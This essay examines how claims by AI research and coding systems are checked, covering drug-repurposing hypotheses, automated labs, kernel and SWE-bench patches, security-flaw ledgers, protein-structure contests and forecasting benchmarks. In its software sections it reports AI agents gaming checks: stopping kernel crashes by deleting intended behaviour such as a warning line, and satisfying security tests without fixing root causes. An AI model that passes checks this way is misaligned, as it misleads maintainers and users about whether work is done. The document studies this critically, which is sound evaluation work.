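Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a leukaemia cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. However, two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, and a dose strong enough for one of them, MOLM-13, would be almost ten times the control's IC50. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. To test that, someone would have to predict how other cell lines will respond before trying the drug on them.

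A drug that works on cells in a dish may not help patients. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug that was another of the hits, inhibited three of the leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nM, but it had already shown limited benefit in a clinical trial with patients whose leukaemia had resisted earlier treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and only another trial could test that proposal.

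### A comparison with a human expert

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes another Co-Scientist project, which included a human competitor. The team studied the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. They grew organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, from human stem cells and triggered scarring with a protein called TGFβ. Some organoids received no TGFβ, some only TGFβ, and others TGFβ with a drug. Three of the drugs had already blocked scarring in the team's earlier experiments. The main comparisons used at least three batches, with more than 30 organoids per treatment.

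Researchers including Gary Peltz asked Co-Scientist about epigenomic changes, which affect how cells use their DNA without altering its sequence. It suggested three proteins that drugs might target, and Peltz picked two others from the literature. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets blocked scarring without poisoning the cells, but drugs against Peltz's targets did not. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

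Five targets are too few for a reliable comparison. If two of the five were bound to work and the AI was no better than chance at picking them, both would be among its three targets 30% of the time. Experts also helped Co-Scientist by choosing its three proposals from the 15 it had ranked highest, according to *AI co-scientist*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

The experiment also does not prove that Peltz was wrong. Drugs against one of Peltz's targets had reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment, and nobody knows whether mice or organoids better predict how patients would respond in this case. Guan and colleagues also added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, whereas patients need treatment for existing scars.

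### One dataset, two effect sizes

The other Nature paper describes Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin searches the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the results, while people do the laboratory work. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues first reported in *Robin* (2025) that they had used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

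Robin proposed ten possible mechanisms for the disease and chose one to pursue. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows debris from the light-sensing cells, and it does this less well in patients. Robin suggested 30 existing drugs that might restore the swallowing. The researchers tested the top five, Robin used the results to propose more, and the researchers tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan.

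To measure swallowing, the team fed the cells beads that glow once inside, and a machine recorded the light from each cell. Whoever analyses the data must decide which signals come from single, living cells, and different choices give different results. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold (by 650%), while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase (75%).

The experiment also differed from the one Robin had suggested, which used fragments of light-sensing cells, the material that the tested cells swallow in the eye. The researchers used beads instead because they had them available. Ripasudil's measured effect is also probably an overestimate, because it was the best of the drugs tested and chance tends to inflate the top result in any such group. A repeat experiment is important for this reason.

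*A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, confirms the effect in cells for ripasudil and a second drug, KL001. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), a note on the publication, mentions a further test in primary human cells, which come directly from tissue. These tests strengthen the result, but the same team ran them, so they are not an independent replication. The wording of the abstract also became more cautious, changing from "a novel treatment" in 2025 to "promising therapeutic candidates" in 2026.

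Even if ripasudil works, it may not have been hard to think of. One paper in Robin's literature search had shown that Y-27632, a drug of the same class, helps human retinal cells engulf more material. Y-27632 was among Robin's first five candidates, and ripasudil followed in the next round. Robin's developers say that nobody had proposed this class of drugs for dry macular degeneration on these grounds. When people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect, Andrew White of FutureHouse replied that what matters is whether it helps patients, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. That answer is good for medicine but insufficient for a test of AI, because a true but obvious hypothesis shows little about what the system can do.

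### Matching an unpublished result

Researchers can check an AI's answer without waiting for a new experiment by asking about one they have finished but not published. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying how certain pieces of DNA, which build their own protein shells and can carry antibiotic resistance genes, get into so many species of bacteria. According to Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the team deliberately gave Co-Scientist a question its members had already explored in unpublished experiments.

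Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top-ranked one was that the shells pick up tails from different viruses and use them to enter different species. The team's experiments had led to the same conclusion.

Much of the answer was already in print, although the prediction couldn't have been copied from the paper that reported it. *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a New Scientist article reposted by Kowatek, reports that Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the same team about how these elements take tails from viruses. At the time, the team thought that the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but it later found that they also use tails floating outside the cell. Penadés said that all the pieces had been published separately and that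 the system put them together. Other AI systems failed to do so, even though some had been given the paper describing the answer.

Co-Scientist therefore did something other systems could not, but its success rate cannot be estimated from a single question chosen by the researchers. The source of an idea can also be harder to establish than it was here. For example, a dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme followed the September 2026 announcement covered in MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026).

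Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, has passed a similar test. It receives a dataset and a research goal, and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) gave it unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice. The original researchers had cooled some of the mice to protect their brains from injury. Kosmos reached the same main conclusion as those researchers, that cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of the 15 chemicals it identified as most important matched theirs.

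But this agreement concerns a single dataset, so it is not a replication. The measurements recorded how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos therefore could not rule out that the brain was making new building blocks. A human analysis of the same data could not rule this out either.

### When a machine reads the instrument

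Robots can make experiments faster. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built around a robot called Eve. Its AI system chooses questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes with minimal human intervention. This is closer to full automation than Robin or Co-Scientist, but the same system proposes a hypothesis and judges whether the experiment supports it. If it misreads an instrument, it can base its next experiment on the mistake.

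An earlier automated laboratory shows how verification can go wrong. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023), a team led by Gerbrand Ceder reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray measurements.

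Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so its software compared each product with patterns simulated from computed structures. Different compounds can have similar patterns. Also, every atom had a fixed place in the computed structures, whereas two elements may share places at random in a real crystal. The A-Lab counted a partly disordered version of a target as a success, even though chemists might already know that version as a different material.

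Robert Palgrave of University College London soon raised what he called "very serious problems" with the analysis, Chemistry World reported. Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials, according to Chemistry World's *New analysis raises doubts over autonomous lab’s materials*. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses the A-Lab to illustrate common mistakes in materials discovery. Ceder defended the results but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

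The A-Lab had tested 353 recipes in 17 days, but its team took more than two years to correct the record, publishing an *Author Correction* in 2026. The researchers removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, and the success rate fell from 71% to 63%. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science, and replaced the word with "inorganic" in the paper's title.

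### Choosing which hypotheses to test

An AI system can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. Gottweis and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation infeasible. Someone therefore has to choose which hypotheses to test, and that choice affects the apparent success rate.

In the first leukaemia experiment, three of the five drugs tested worked, or 60%. Nobody tested the other 25 on the list, so the success rate for all 30 could be anywhere from 10% to 93%, depending on how many of those would have worked. The oncologists favoured drugs with good evidence behind them, so the untested ones were probably worse on average. The 60% therefore reflects the choices of both Co-Scientist and the oncologists.

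Gottweis and colleagues also did not report testing a comparison group of drugs that oncologists had picked without the system. If, for example, 40% of such drugs would have passed, a group of five would include at least three successes about 32% of the time, so the result could easily have occurred without any help from AI.

FutureHouse's first round tested Robin's judgement more directly because the researchers took the five candidates it ranked highest. But the result doesn't show whether Robin's other 25 candidates were worse. A better design would mix candidates from the AI, human experts and a random draw, and hide their origin from the people running the experiment. This would cost more because much of the laboratory's time would go to drugs that nobody expected to work.

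Prior work is also hard to find because scientists often don't publish failures. Gottweis and colleagues list this as a limitation of Co-Scientist, which has little access to negative results and so may propose an idea that looks new only because the laboratories that tried it never reported the failure.

### Attempts at a standard score

Since experiments are so expensive, developers often score the hypotheses themselves. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Hypotheses compete in pairs, an AI model picks the better one, and the winner gains points. In the usual version, the probability that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

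P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis with a 400-point lead should therefore win about 91% of the time.

Across 203 research goals, an AI judge rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses more highly the longer the system worked, but this doesn't show that the later hypotheses were more often true. Human experts favored Co-Scientist only slightly when they ranked it and three ordinary AI models from best (1) to worst (4) on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5. Four AI models that judged a similar contest on 15 goals all put Co-Scientist first.

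Mitchener and colleagues scored Kosmos one statement at a time. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each against the literature or their own analysis of the data. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
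| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure of 79.4% overstates how reliable the discoveries are, because a discovery usually depends on the interpretation. If errors are independent, a conclusion that needs one statement of each type has all three right only about 41% of the time. The sample also included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

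Mitchener and colleagues also measured output in months of human work. Research groups that collaborated on the project estimated that a full run did about six months' worth. A calculation that allowed 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each data analysis gave about four months. Neither figure measures whether the conclusions are right, and the calculation counts every paper equally, whether or not it led to a discovery.

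A benchmark can check more directly whether an answer is true if the organisers already have the experimental results and keep them hidden. *Apodex Discovery* does this for some of its problems, and the protein-structure contest CASP does it with newly determined structures. Checking an answer then takes almost no effort, but the benchmark can score only hypotheses that somebody has already tested. If a system proposes a drug that nobody has tried, the organisers have no result to compare the proposal with.

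## What do unfixed software bugs measure?

Checking a software fix is faster than running a laboratory experiment but less conclusive than checking a proof. A program can test a proposed fix in minutes, but a fix that passes the tests may still be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified avoids part of this difficulty by using bugs that developers have already fixed and taking its tests from their repairs. Even benchmarks described as "live" tend to work this way. *SWE-bench Goes Live* presents 1,319 tasks based on problems reported since 2024, which makes contamination less likely, but developers had already solved those problems. Examiners need another way to check fixes for bugs that are still open.

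### When the crash stops

One possible check is whether a program still crashes. Google runs a tool called Syzkaller that feeds unusual inputs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to trigger crashes. A companion system, syzbot, reports crashes and tracks fixes. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) counts over 1,500 open kernel bugs on syzbot and over 6,500 fixed ones. Many reports include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash. A patch has failed if the reproducer still crashes the patched kernel, which can be checked without a human fix for comparison.

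In *kAgent*, Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent on 279 of these bugs. They chose bugs that developers had already fixed so they could compare the agent's patches with the developers' own. The agent reads the crash report, proposes a cause, writes a patch, rebuilds the kernel and runs the reproducer for up to ten minutes. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it stopped about 65% of the crashes when told which file to repair, and 54.5% when it had to find the file itself.

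The researchers then examined 79 patches that had stopped a crash. Only 26 were equivalent to the developers' fix. Twelve addressed the right cause imperfectly, and the other 41 stopped the crash by changing or removing something the kernel was supposed to do. In one case, the bug made the kernel reach a line that warns developers of an unexpected situation. The developers added code to handle the situation, but the agent deleted the warning.

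Mathai and colleagues also tried some newer Syzkaller bugs and have validated two of the agent's fixes. One bug arose when the driver for a Wacom device received a packet length of zero. The agent added a check that makes the driver stop with an error in that case. Kernel developers were discussing the bug at the same time and suggested the same check in a different function. Their agreement is better evidence for the fix than the absence of a crash, but we can't calculate a success rate from two successes without knowing how many bugs the agent tried.

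### When the tests pass

A project's existing tests can show that a patch has not broken something else, but usually not that it fixes the reported bug, because a test that covered the bug would already have failed. Somebody therefore has to write a new test, which may be too strict or too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject a different but valid solution.

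*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, measured the opposite error. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for three SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR therefore treats the result as a warning about benchmark scores, not as a limit on what the agents can do.

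A newer model had a similar problem. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. They rejected 134 of the 425 passing patches, nearly a third, which lowered the success rate to 58.2% of the 500 tasks. That rate may be slightly too low, since developers might have accepted some of the differences.

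### Stating what a correct fix must do

A formal specification states what the repaired code must do for every input, so a computer can prove that the code does it. One SWE-Proof task concerns a plotting library that sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's bounds from too few points. The specification describes the smallest box that contains all the points. For a box with sides xₘᵢₙ, xₘₐₓ, yₘᵢₙ and yₘₐₓ, every point (x, y) must satisfy

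xₘᵢₙ ≤ x ≤ xₘₐₓ and yₘᵢₙ ≤ y ≤ yₘₐₓ,

and each side of the box must touch at least one point. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 5), the box must run from 1 to 3 across and from 2 to 5 upwards. Without the second condition, a box from 0 to 100 in both directions would also pass, and the histogram would shrink to a speck.

Ma and colleagues wrote such specifications for all 500 tasks and used three verification systems, two of them based on Lean. The proofs cover only the new or changed code. The researchers assume certain properties of any existing function that this code calls, and check those properties by running the function on many inputs. They also have to check that the verified version matches the Python patch, so they call their guarantee well supported but not a proof.

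Giving Claude a correct specification raised its score on the hidden tests from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification system. Asking it to write its own specification made almost no difference. In a separate test, only 46% to 61% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI models. Most of those that failed left out part of what the fix had to do. A patch could therefore come with a valid proof and still leave part of the bug in place, much as a valid Lean proof can settle a formal statement that doesn't match the original conjecture.

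This is a serious limitation for unfixed bugs. When Ma and colleagues' AI agents wrote the correct specifications, they could see the developers' fix and its tests. For an unfixed bug, somebody would have to work out the specification from the bug report, and Claude failed most often at that step.

### When a maintainer accepts the fix

Maintainers can judge a fix without an answer key, and they look at more than whether the code works. Syzbot now sends them AI-written patches for unfixed kernel bugs. According to *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026), a reviewer can reject a patch, ask the agent for changes, or approve it for the public mailing lists. A reviewer who approves a patch signs it and takes responsibility for it. By early August 2026, maintainers had merged nine of these patches into the kernel and approved four more. Nogikh doesn't say how many the agent had attempted.

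| Evaluation | Bugs | Passed an automatic check | Passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Already fixed | Patches that passed hidden tests | Maintainers would merge about half |
| Ma and colleagues | Already fixed | 425 of 500 passed hidden tests | 291 survived an AI audit |
| Mathai and colleagues | Already fixed | 79 examined patches stopped the crash | 26 matched the developers' fix |
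| Nogikh | Live | Number not stated | 9 merged, 4 approved |

Whether a patch is accepted depends on more than its quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. Of these, 126 showed a visible technical failure, 110 were rejected for process reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive, and 117 had no identifiable reason for rejection. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that reviewers had abandoned most unmerged agent pull requests.

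Maintainers also accept changes they have not tested. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,105 changes in which agents claimed to have fixed a performance problem. Maintainers merged 57% of them. One project owner merged an agent's 19-line change four minutes after opening it, with no review or comment. Acceptance was lower in large projects (44%) than in small ones (64%), so an agent's acceptance rate depends partly on which projects it sends changes to.

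*FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is meant to reflect maintainers' judgement without requiring them to review each solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a marking guide written by maintainers, which covers criteria such as style and the risk of breaking existing features.

Another check is whether developers later have to revert the fix. This takes months, and a bad fix can survive because nobody triggers the remaining fault. Security fixes are especially hard to judge this way, since ordinary users may never trigger the flaw. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two 2026 models on six serious security flaws. The models often satisfied the tests without removing the root cause, though six flaws are too few to estimate a general failure rate.

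### Finding flaws nobody knew about

AI systems can also search for unknown flaws. This search has no fixed list of questions, and nobody knows how many flaws exist. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives security researchers access to the company's strongest models for this purpose. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of them. Until Anthropic can safely publish a flaw's details, the ledger shows only a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its description. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the description.

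On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

These rows do not form a simple sequence. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false. Many confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

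Reports, confirmed flaws and merged fixes have to be counted separately, because two reports may describe the same flaw, and maintainers may never fix a confirmed flaw if they consider it harmless in practice. A fix also does not prove that the AI's report was needed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched if a fix arrives after the report, whether or not the report prompted it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found in September that developers had fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

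Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has become the project's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had reported 4,866 that were not yet marked as fixed and had yet to report another 193.

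The ledger lists 217 fixes, about a third of the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. A likely reason is that the ledger omits a flaw's details until a disclosure period ends, so its count of fixes lags. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German outlet KIberblick, points out that neither source covers flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and patch privately. It concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is justified and some misreads the figures.

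Comparing fixes with all 37,966 candidates makes the project look worse than it is, because maintainers cannot fix flaws nobody has told them about. By the dashboard's figures, about 12% of reported flaws have been patched. The share was about 6% in May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). Even 12% is low, but fixes take time, and many of the reports were recent.

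Anthropic also says that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. That figure comes from the security firms and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not plan to fix. Maintainers can be much stricter. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by VulnCheck's review, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet decided on nine. That makes 24% of the 25 he had decided on. This is one project, and its reports had not necessarily gone through the firms, so the 24% does not refute the 94.2%. But whether a flaw counts as real clearly depends on who is judging. Garrity found a similar gap in severity ratings. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

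### The burden on maintainers

A wrong bug report does more harm than a wrong answer to a benchmark question because it takes up a maintainer's time, and many maintainers are volunteers. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) identifies human review as the kernel's main bottleneck. AI reviewers now comment on proposed patches, but they often claim there is a bug without supplying a program that demonstrates it, so a person has to investigate. One kernel reviewer gave up memory-management duties because of the time lost to poor AI patches, according to Tom's Hardware (*Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*).

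Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said in March 2026 that AI-generated bug reports had recently gone from junk to real, according to Slashdot. But when he asked a model for problems and fixes, about a third of its 60 results were wrong. In August he announced a ban on AI-assisted patches in the kernel's staging area, which holds drivers that are not yet up to standard. The ban exempts security fixes that the sender has tested on the hardware.

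Other developers are trying to do more of the checking before they contact maintainers. Tan (2026), in *[RFC] VEGA*, reported that an AI auditing tool had found hundreds of valid kernel bugs. Student volunteers had helped work on fixes for more than 100, but the remaining queue was too long for them. Tan proposed a public dashboard where each report would include a reproducer and a suggested fix, and a limit on how many reports go to the mailing lists. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot review its findings fast enough and offers free scans to projects that ask for them, but those projects have to sort the results themselves.

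Reports that include good fixes may reduce the burden. Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in one recent version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that by November he saw signs that the number of AI patches had peaked.

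### Many results, but noisy ones

Bugs provide far more test results than conjectures do. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures, of which GPT-6 Astra settled two, whereas syzbot alone reports about 1,500 new kernel findings a year. If a system succeeds half the time, a sample of 68 problems gives its success rate to within about 12 percentage points, and 1,500 problems give it to within about 2.5.

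Software bugs often stay open only because nobody has had time to fix them. Nogikh notes that even when the cause is obvious, drafting, testing and sending a patch takes considerable effort. In the mailing-list discussion *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, one kernel developer refused to spend personal time getting syzbot's list down to zero. Fixing such a bug is useful, but it does not show that an AI system can do something experts cannot.

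Testing more bugs also doesn't correct a check that accepts wrong patches. In Mathai and colleagues' review, three times as many patches stopped a crash as were equivalent to the developers' fix. A larger sample would make both counts more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

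## What can be learned from questions whose answers arrive later?

A prospective evaluation uses questions whose answers will be available by a known date, such as who will win an election next month. Systems submit their answers before anyone, or anyone outside the organisers, knows the truth. The organisers then grade the answers against the outcome of an event or a laboratory measurement, so they need neither a formal proof nor a panel of referees. They also avoid the weak checks that make results on software bugs so noisy. The main examples in AI are contests in predicting protein shapes and forecasting world events.

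### Proteins that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well computer methods can predict the shape from the sequence.

CASP's organisers ask laboratories for structures that they have nearly finished measuring and expect to publish soon. They release only the sequences, and research groups submit predicted shapes before the measurements become public. In the 2024 round, called CASP16, 56 laboratory groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports that 110 research groups submitted more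 than 128,000 predictions.

Predictors cannot look up a target's structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, because the laboratory has not yet released it. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes this evaluation as blind. The assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and contestants may not contact them. A program can still get part of the answer by adapting the shape of a closely related protein already in the archive, so for some categories in 2026, CASP looked for targets without such relatives.

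The traditional measure of accuracy for a single protein is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many amino acids lie close to their measured positions. It uses four limits, of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and averages the results:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, and so on. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a prediction puts 80 of them within 1 ångström, 120 within 2, 160 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the score is 70. A prediction with the right overall shape but imprecise details still gets partial credit, and one badly misplaced loop costs only the share of amino acids in that loop.

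In 2018, computer methods got the overall fold of most proteins in the CASP contest right for the first time. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT score of 92.4, and many of its structures were about as accurate as experimental ones. The result was convincing partly because DeepMind had not chosen the proteins and could not have trained on their structures, which researchers had not yet released.

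### After single proteins

AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. That would have saturated a benchmark with fixed questions, but CASP could ask laboratories for harder structures. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly in 2022, but CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in 2024. Even the leading groups that year predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

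The 2026 round, CASP17, concentrated on what deep learning still does badly. One category covered antibodies and other immune proteins bound to their targets, which CASP calls a major failure area. Others covered drug-like molecules bound to proteins, molecules that switch between shapes, and RNA and DNA, for which deep learning in 2024 was usually no better than older methods. The contest still included single proteins if they were unusually difficult, for example because they sit in cell membranes or have few known relatives. For complexes, predictors first had to work out how many copies of each chain the complex contained. The organisers then revealed the number and let them try again, so that assessors could distinguish errors in counting the chains from errors in arranging them.

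CASP17's results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best candidate. A method can rank first because it beat its rivals while its predictions are still far from the measured structures, so the rankings do not show whether the plateau has ended.

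CASP's protection against leaks lasts only until the laboratories publish the structures. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, mentions a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models attempted the same task as early CASP contestants and beat the best automatic methods of that time, but the structures from those contests have been public for decades. Ouyang tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 with stronger controls against memorisation and concluded that such models rely on recall. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to protein databases and much worse without it. That is weaker evidence of memorisation, because specialised programs such as AlphaFold 2 also search databases. Entering the general-purpose models in the next CASP would be a cleaner test.

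### Scoring a forecast

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same design to world events. It takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people trade on the probability of an event, and from forecasting websites, where people post their estimates. A program generates the rest from regularly updated databases. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

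Every two weeks the organisers draw 1,000 questions for AI systems and release them 24 hours before the forecasts are due, which leaves too little time to answer them by hand. The answers cannot be in any model's training data because the events have not happened. Earlier tests used past events that took place after the stated end date of a model's training data. Karger and colleagues distrust this method because that date can be wrong, and later rounds of training can add newer facts.

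For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) answered a sample of 200 questions in 2024. Each member of the public had an hour to answer 20 questions. The superforecasters had nine days and could discuss their forecasts during roughly the second half. ForecastBench uses each group's median forecast.

Karger and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

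(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives one event a 90% chance, another 60% and a third 20%, and only the first one happens. The scores are

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

(0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

and their average is about 0.137. Somebody who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

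Forecasters get the best score on average by giving their true opinion. If an event has probability p, the expected score of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. The second term, p(1 − p), is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and it varies by question. Scores are therefore directly comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

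### The standings in 2026

In 2024 the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The model had even seen the crowd's current forecast on the market questions. By October 2025 AI systems had pushed the public's median forecast from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd, according to Metaculus, a forecasting website.

AI systems took longer to catch up with the superforecasters. ForecastBench now uses a scale that adjusts for question difficulty, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions, 80.3% to 75.8%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models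 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. On an early leaderboard that covers only database questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The comparison has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. Its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and have not answered the questions that the newer AI systems faced. The comparison therefore depends entirely on a statistical adjustment, which becomes less reliable with time. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

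Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the outcome, made this its main objection in *Not So Fast*. It also complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, though Karger and colleagues describe a group stage. Its more interesting objection is that an AI system can do well on market questions by repeating the crowd's opinion. ForecastBench gives AI systems the market's current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

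In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the market price it was given. Of 527 forecasters by August 11, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by a convincing margin after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, at the usual 5% threshold, 527 tests could produce about 26 apparent winners by luck. The two forecasters that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters. Cassi may therefore match the superforecasters without having any information that the market price doesn't already reflect, but the superforecasters haven't shown that they have any either.

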